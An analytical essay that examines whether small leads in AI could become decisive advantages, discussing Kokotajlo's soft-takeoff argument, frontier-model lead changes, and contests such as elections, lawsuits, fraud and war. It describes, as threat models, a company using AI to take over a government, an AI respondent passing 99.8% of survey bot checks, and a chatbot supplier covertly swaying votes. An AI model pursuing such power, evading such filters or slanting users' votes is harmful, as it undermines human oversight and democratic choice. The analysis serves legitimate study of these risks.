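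Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one party could come to dominate even in a gradual transition. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority, in technology and otherwise, to take over the world, whether or not anyone tries. He described a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a technological lead of 30 years had probably been enough for domination during and after the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough if everything happens 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of that length are fairly common, so a company that already had one and kept it for a few years might gain a decisive advantage.

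Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) identifies a mistake in his step about keeping the lead. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year. The leader is one year ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and finds the missing 100 in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would have to keep 1,000 ideas to itself.

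He compares the leader and its rival to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each car relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows, but the second car always reaches any given point three seconds after the first. This represents every project keeping all its discoveries to itself. If a strong wind provides 90% of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the time gap becomes much smaller. The wind represents published research and other progress that everyone can use.

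Suppose two developers each double their strength every year and one is two months ahead. The leader is about 12% stronger, which under the contest success function gives it a 64% chance of winning a contest with a decisiveness of m = 5. If progress speeds up until both double every month and the leader is still two months ahead, it is four times as strong and its chance rises to 99.9%. But if the faster pace also cuts its lead to five days, it is again about 12% stronger and its chance is still 64%. Feedback in AI research could therefore turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, provided that the leader's progress comes mostly from work its rivals cannot see.

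Kokotajlo still thinks a leader could win if it did enough of the research itself. He suggests that one company making 30% of the strategically relevant progress would probably be enough, if it did so at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Suppose the leader learns 100 ideas a year, 10 of them private, and the rival learns only the 90 public ones. The rival falls another 10 ideas behind each year, which is about six weeks of its own progress, so after three years it is about four months behind. If 30 of the 100 ideas are private, it falls about five months behind each year and is about fifteen months behind after three. The gap would be smaller if the rival made discoveries of its own or hired people who knew the private ideas.

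By this reasoning, secrecy matters as much as speed. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report are a small sign that at least one laboratory believes it has methods that others lack and could copy. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's review argues that leaks and espionage may not speed up as much as research, so secrets would become more valuable before anyone could steal them. Kokotajlo agrees that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid progress, but is not sure that it outweighs the effect of shrinking leads.

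A company would also have to use its advantage against governments with armies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose views supporters of a gradual transition often cite, told Kokotajlo that a major power might well pull ahead and win a war easily, but that he did not expect this of smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company using AI to help it take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it. The outcome would then depend on politics, where a lead in AI research may be much less useful.

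### Seven weeks at the top

So far the lead has changed too often to support a decisive advantage. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 lead changes by June 2026. Since then, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Seven weeks is 0.13 years, less than half of Kokotajlo's minimum of 0.3 years.

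These figures understate how long a company can stay ahead, because Epoch counts a change of lead even when a company replaces its own leading model with a better one. Epoch's scores suggest that OpenAI held first place for seven months from mid-April 2025, with four models in a row. Some other changes of lead may not be real, since Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score, however small. The index also dates each model from its release, so it cannot show how far ahead unreleased models are. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models that METR examined between July and October 2026.

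Countries have held longer leads than single models. Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. That lead falls within Kokotajlo's window of 0.3 to 3 years, but the window applies only once technology in general is advancing 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. A doubled pace on AI benchmarks at one company is a much smaller change. Open-weight models also follow the best closed ones by about four months, so much of the progress is still shared, like the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison.

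The frequent changes are roughly what we would expect from a contest with low decisiveness between nearly equal sides. Jia and colleagues' innovation tournaments, where m = 1, may be a better model for AI research than a battle. Developers try to outdo each other, but they can rarely make each other's experiments fail. A laboratory that comes second can still sell its model and usually has time to release a better one.

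The first two thresholds do not require an opponent either. Even without competitors, a laboratory's progress could change suddenly if it automated its last human task or if r rose above 1. AI research resembles a battle only if a laboratory can use its lead to win some other contest before rivals catch up. A laboratory with a seven-week lead might have time to break into a competitor's network, since an attack can take hours, but almost certainly not to equip an army.

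## Elections, lawsuits, fraud and other candidates

An election resembles a battle more than AI research does. Rival candidates want the same votes, only one wins the seat, and the losers usually wait years for another chance. A campaign has time to copy a method its rival starts using months before the vote, but it can do little about one it first sees three days before.

Campaigns have used AI to make advertisements, write software and sort voter data. Conversation is the use most likely to change many votes, because a model can talk to thousands of people at once and answer each one's objections.

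### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

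| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions and had good reason to try hard. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

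The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

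In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by much the same team, found sizable effects on signing petitions too, but it found that conversations packed with information, which work best for changing opinions, work less well for getting people to act. An AI tuned to change opinions may therefore not be the best one for a campaign that wants people to act.

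### Votes for a candidate

People may hold their choice of candidate more firmly than their view of a policy. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments that David Rand and colleagues ran before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants said whom they were likely to vote for, then talked to a model that argued for one of the candidates. The American experiment had 2,306 participants.

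The full paper, by Hause Lin and colleagues, reports that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about ten points, perhaps because they had weaker opinions of the candidates. Rand says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the conversations took about six minutes and had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement.

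These effects fade over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier study of political opinions, covered in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations in the last week or two before the vote, which would also leave its rival the least time to respond.

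### From conversations to votes

Suppose a campaign's conversations switch 5 in 100 of the voters they reach, and they reach a tenth of the electorate. Half a percent of voters then change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin between them moves by a full point. In general, if a campaign reaches a share r of voters and switches a share s of those,

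change in margin = 2 · r · s

We have to subtract the effect of the rival's conversations from this figure. If the rival reaches 8% of voters and is equally persuasive, it takes back 0.8 points, leaving a net gain of 0.2. The two effects may not cancel exactly even if both sides reach the same number of voters. If we treat the American results as chances of voting for a candidate, and each side had reached a tenth of the electorate, all of them supporters of the other candidate, Harris would have gained about half a point.

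A one-point gain does little for a candidate's chance of winning unless the race is very close. Suppose the final margin typically differs from the forecast by 4 points (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). A one-point gain then raises a tied candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Going from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes about ten points. By the formula, a campaign that switched 5 of every 100 voters it talked to would gain that much only if it talked to the entire electorate and the other side didn't respond.

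Republican and Democratic consultants already use AI. In a March 2026 survey of 213 consultants by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2026), nearly six in ten used it every day. Democrats lagged behind Republicans, but adoption was growing in both parties. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), vendors said their campaign clients avoid publicity partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how voters will react.

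### Who talks to a campaign's AI?

The experiments paid people to have the conversations. A campaign has to find people who will do it for nothing, and few will.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided and invited them to question an AI assistant. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that slightly over 10,000 replied, or about 1%. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that another firm got about 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts. Javaid quotes a vendor who puts the response rate at 5 to 10%, but the vendor's own totals, 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, also give a rate of about 1%. The rates may differ because some people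 received several texts, or because the vendor doesn't count a one-word reply as a conversation.

At that rate, texting every voter once reaches 1% of the electorate instead of 10%, and the margin moves by a tenth of a point. In a state with 4 million voters, reaching a tenth of them would take about 40 million texts, or ten per voter, and more if later texts got fewer replies, as they surely would. One woman in Ohio told Javaid that she already gets up to five political texts a day and that they make her "super, super annoyed".

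The people who reply may also differ from paid participants. Some will already be supporters, and some will want an argument. Vendors also make the conversations less persuasive by keeping the messages short. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, has its bots send one sentence at a time, which suits a phone but rules out the long, fact-filled replies that beat the debaters.

The older practice of texting supporters to remind them to vote seems to bring a campaign more votes than inviting opponents or undecided voters to talk to an AI. Northeastern University (2026) describes a study in which ordinary text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, or about 2.5 votes for every 1,000 supporters reminded. Inviting 1,000 opponents or undecided voters to talk to an AI leads to about ten conversations and half a switched vote, which changes the margin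 by one vote.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of getting the voter's attention. The saving is useful, but campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily.

Disclosure could reduce the effect further, depending on what campaigns have to disclose. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that labelling a chatbot as AI made no difference to how persuasive it was, but telling people it was trying to persuade them cut agreement by about 6.8 points out of 100. California and North Dakota require campaigns to identify a virtual assistant in the first message, and this evidence suggests that would change little.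 Some effect would probably remain even with a warning about intent, since Rand's participants were persuaded even though they knew what the AI was trying to do.

AI conversations could still matter in a very close race. If 5% of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had switched candidates, the margin would have moved by 1,000 votes. That would not have changed the result there, because Taylor won easily, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

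### The 2026 midterms

The American midterms of November 2026 were the first large test of AI in political advertising. Spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, most of it Republican, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The Democrats won by a landslide. Two of the candidates the ads attacked, Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and James Talarico in Texas, won their Senate races.

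The result shows that heavy spending on AI advertisements could not overcome a strong national mood. The advertisements may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them. Many showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have resented the manipulation. Both sides used AI. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that El-Sayed's campaign paid $170,000 to a company that holds AI text conversations with voters.

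Voters also start conversations with chatbots about elections themselves. In surveys, between 8% and 40% of American adults say they have done this, depending on the question. In CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same questions with ChatGPT's memory of their earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. A slant like this would tend to keep voters with the party they already support. ChatGPT recommended a particular vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers.

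A deliberate slant by the company that runs the chatbot would be more worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign has equally good AI, power may pass to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose a fifth of voters discussed an election with one company's model, and it persuaded 1 in 100 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. The margin would move by 0.4 percentage points, four times the effect of sending every voter one text, and the campaigns might not notice in time to respond. CITP Blog's audit found nothing of this kind.

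### Lawsuits

A lawsuit that goes to trial passes three of the tests: the other side resists, the court gives a verdict, and the winner may take everything in dispute. But lawyers usually have weeks to answer each other, and most cases settle.

When the parties to a lawsuit settle, a better chance of winning at trial changes the payment gradually instead of turning a loss into a win. If a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning £1 million and a trial would cost each side £50,000, the plaintiff should accept anything above £350,000 and the defendant should pay anything up to £450,000. If better AI raises the plaintiff's chance to 50%, both limits rise by £100,000 and the parties agree on a larger sum.

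AI can make legal work considerably faster. In a randomised trial with 127 law students, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025) by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview raised productivity by roughly 34 to 140%, depending on the task, but also introduced some invented material. The students had no opponent, so the trial did not measure how much more often a lawyer with AI would win. AI may have a larger effect on the number of cases, because claims that were once too expensive to bring become worth filing.

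### Bidding for work

A single sealed bid for a contract passes all four tests, as does a sealed bid for a house. But most firms bid repeatedly, so an improvement shows up as a few more contracts a year.

AI can also make bids harder to tell apart. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small jobs. Before language models, employers valued proposals tailored to the job because they took effort to write, which was a sign of an able worker. Employers stopped valuing them after language models arrived. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written proposals carried no information, employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The first bidders to use AI may have gained an advantage, but good writing no longer helped bidders win once everyone could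 produce it.

### Fraud against filters

Banks, insurers and survey companies use automatic filters to stop fraud. Their losses depend on the small share of attempts that get through. If fraudsters improve enough that a filter stops 95% of attempts instead of 99%, losses rise fivefold, even though the filter still looks effective.

A filter can also fail almost completely. Companies that run paid online surveys include trick questions to catch people who answer carelessly or use bots to collect the money. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. He calculated that adding 10 to 52 of its responses, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

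Anyone who relied only on those checks lost their protection as soon as such a system existed. But the defender can change the filter, for example by checking identities, and the new version protects every survey at once. A bank can also delay suspicious payments, much as an exchange halts trading. The danger is greatest before anyone notices that the filter has stopped working, and noticing could take a long time because a convincing fake answer looks like a real one.

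### Drones and command

AI-assisted drones in Ukraine show how a sudden jump in the success of individual attacks can leave a war largely unchanged. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact, but software that recognises the target can guide the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

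Soldiers had already been making up for the low hit rate by sending more drones. If each has a 15% chance of hitting, eight of them have a 73% chance of at least one hit, about the same as one drone with a 75% chance. The improvement cuts the number of drones needed to destroy a target to roughly an eighth, which matters a great deal in a long war but doesn't by itself break a front. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, while both armies were adopting new drones and ways to counter them.

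A breakthrough like the one at Sedan would require using the cheaper drones differently, for instance by concentrating them on one part of the front with troops ready to advance. AI could help with the planning. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human planners took 16 minutes to produce three. A general describing the results said that not all of the software's plans were viable. Planning this quickly might decide a battle in which the enemy must respond within minutes, but the battle could also be lost if the plan fails.

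### Software and medicine

Software development has benefited from AI more than most work, but it fails the tests. Programmers have competitors, but nobody tries to stop them from writing code, and a slightly better program rarely takes the whole market. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. People still have to decide what to build, check it and get others to use it, so much of the gain never reaches users.

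Medicine has no opponent who studies the doctor's methods. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom and colleagues from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that used an existing OpenAI model to check their decisions and warn them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, though their patients did not report significantly better recoveries.

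Besides integrating the model, Penda had to train clinicians and encourage them to act on the warnings, and another company would have to do the same in its own clinics. The change is sudden and important for a patient who avoids a wrong diagnosis, but across a health system it builds up as adoption spreads.

### One contest or many

A firm that bids for hundreds of contracts a year is in the same position as a criminal who will rob any company. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, but the total won changes smoothly because each prize is separate.

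A small change in the total can still have a sudden effect if another prize, such as control of a legislature, depends on it. Suppose 60 seats are competitive, and a party's expected margins in them are spread evenly from a 10-point defeat to a 10-point victory. If the party improves its margin by one point in every seat, it wins about three more seats. Republicans won the US House of Representatives by 220 seats to 215 in 2024, so losing three seats to Democrats would have cost them their majority.

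The results of repeated contests also don't average out when an early result changes how hard each side tries later. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, show mathematically that a lucky early win can discourage the side that falls behind, so the leader then wins more easily. They mention American presidential primaries and the patent dispute between Apple and Samsung, which ran in several countries from 2011 to 2018. In contests like these, a small advantage from AI might matter most at the start. The discouragement is weaker when the trailing side has a good chance of catching up, as when winning the contest requires several victories in a row.

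The table applies the four tests to each area and adds whether people usually face one contest or many.

| Area | Active opponent | Discrete result | Winner takes most | Little time to respond | One contest or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only near the vote | One every few years, often in many seats at once |
| Lawsuits | Yes | At trial, but most settle | At trial | Rarely | One for most people, many for insurers |
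| Bidding for contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each contract | Yes, after the deadline | Usually many |
| Fraud against filters | Yes | Yes, for each attempt | No, many fraudsters can profit | Until someone notices and changes the filter | Many |
| Armed conflict | Yes | Sometimes | Often | In a breakthrough, but not in a long war | Many engagements in one war |
| Software development | Competitors, but little direct resistance | No | Rarely | No | Many |
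| Medicine | No | For a patient, sometimes | No | No opponent to respond to | Many |
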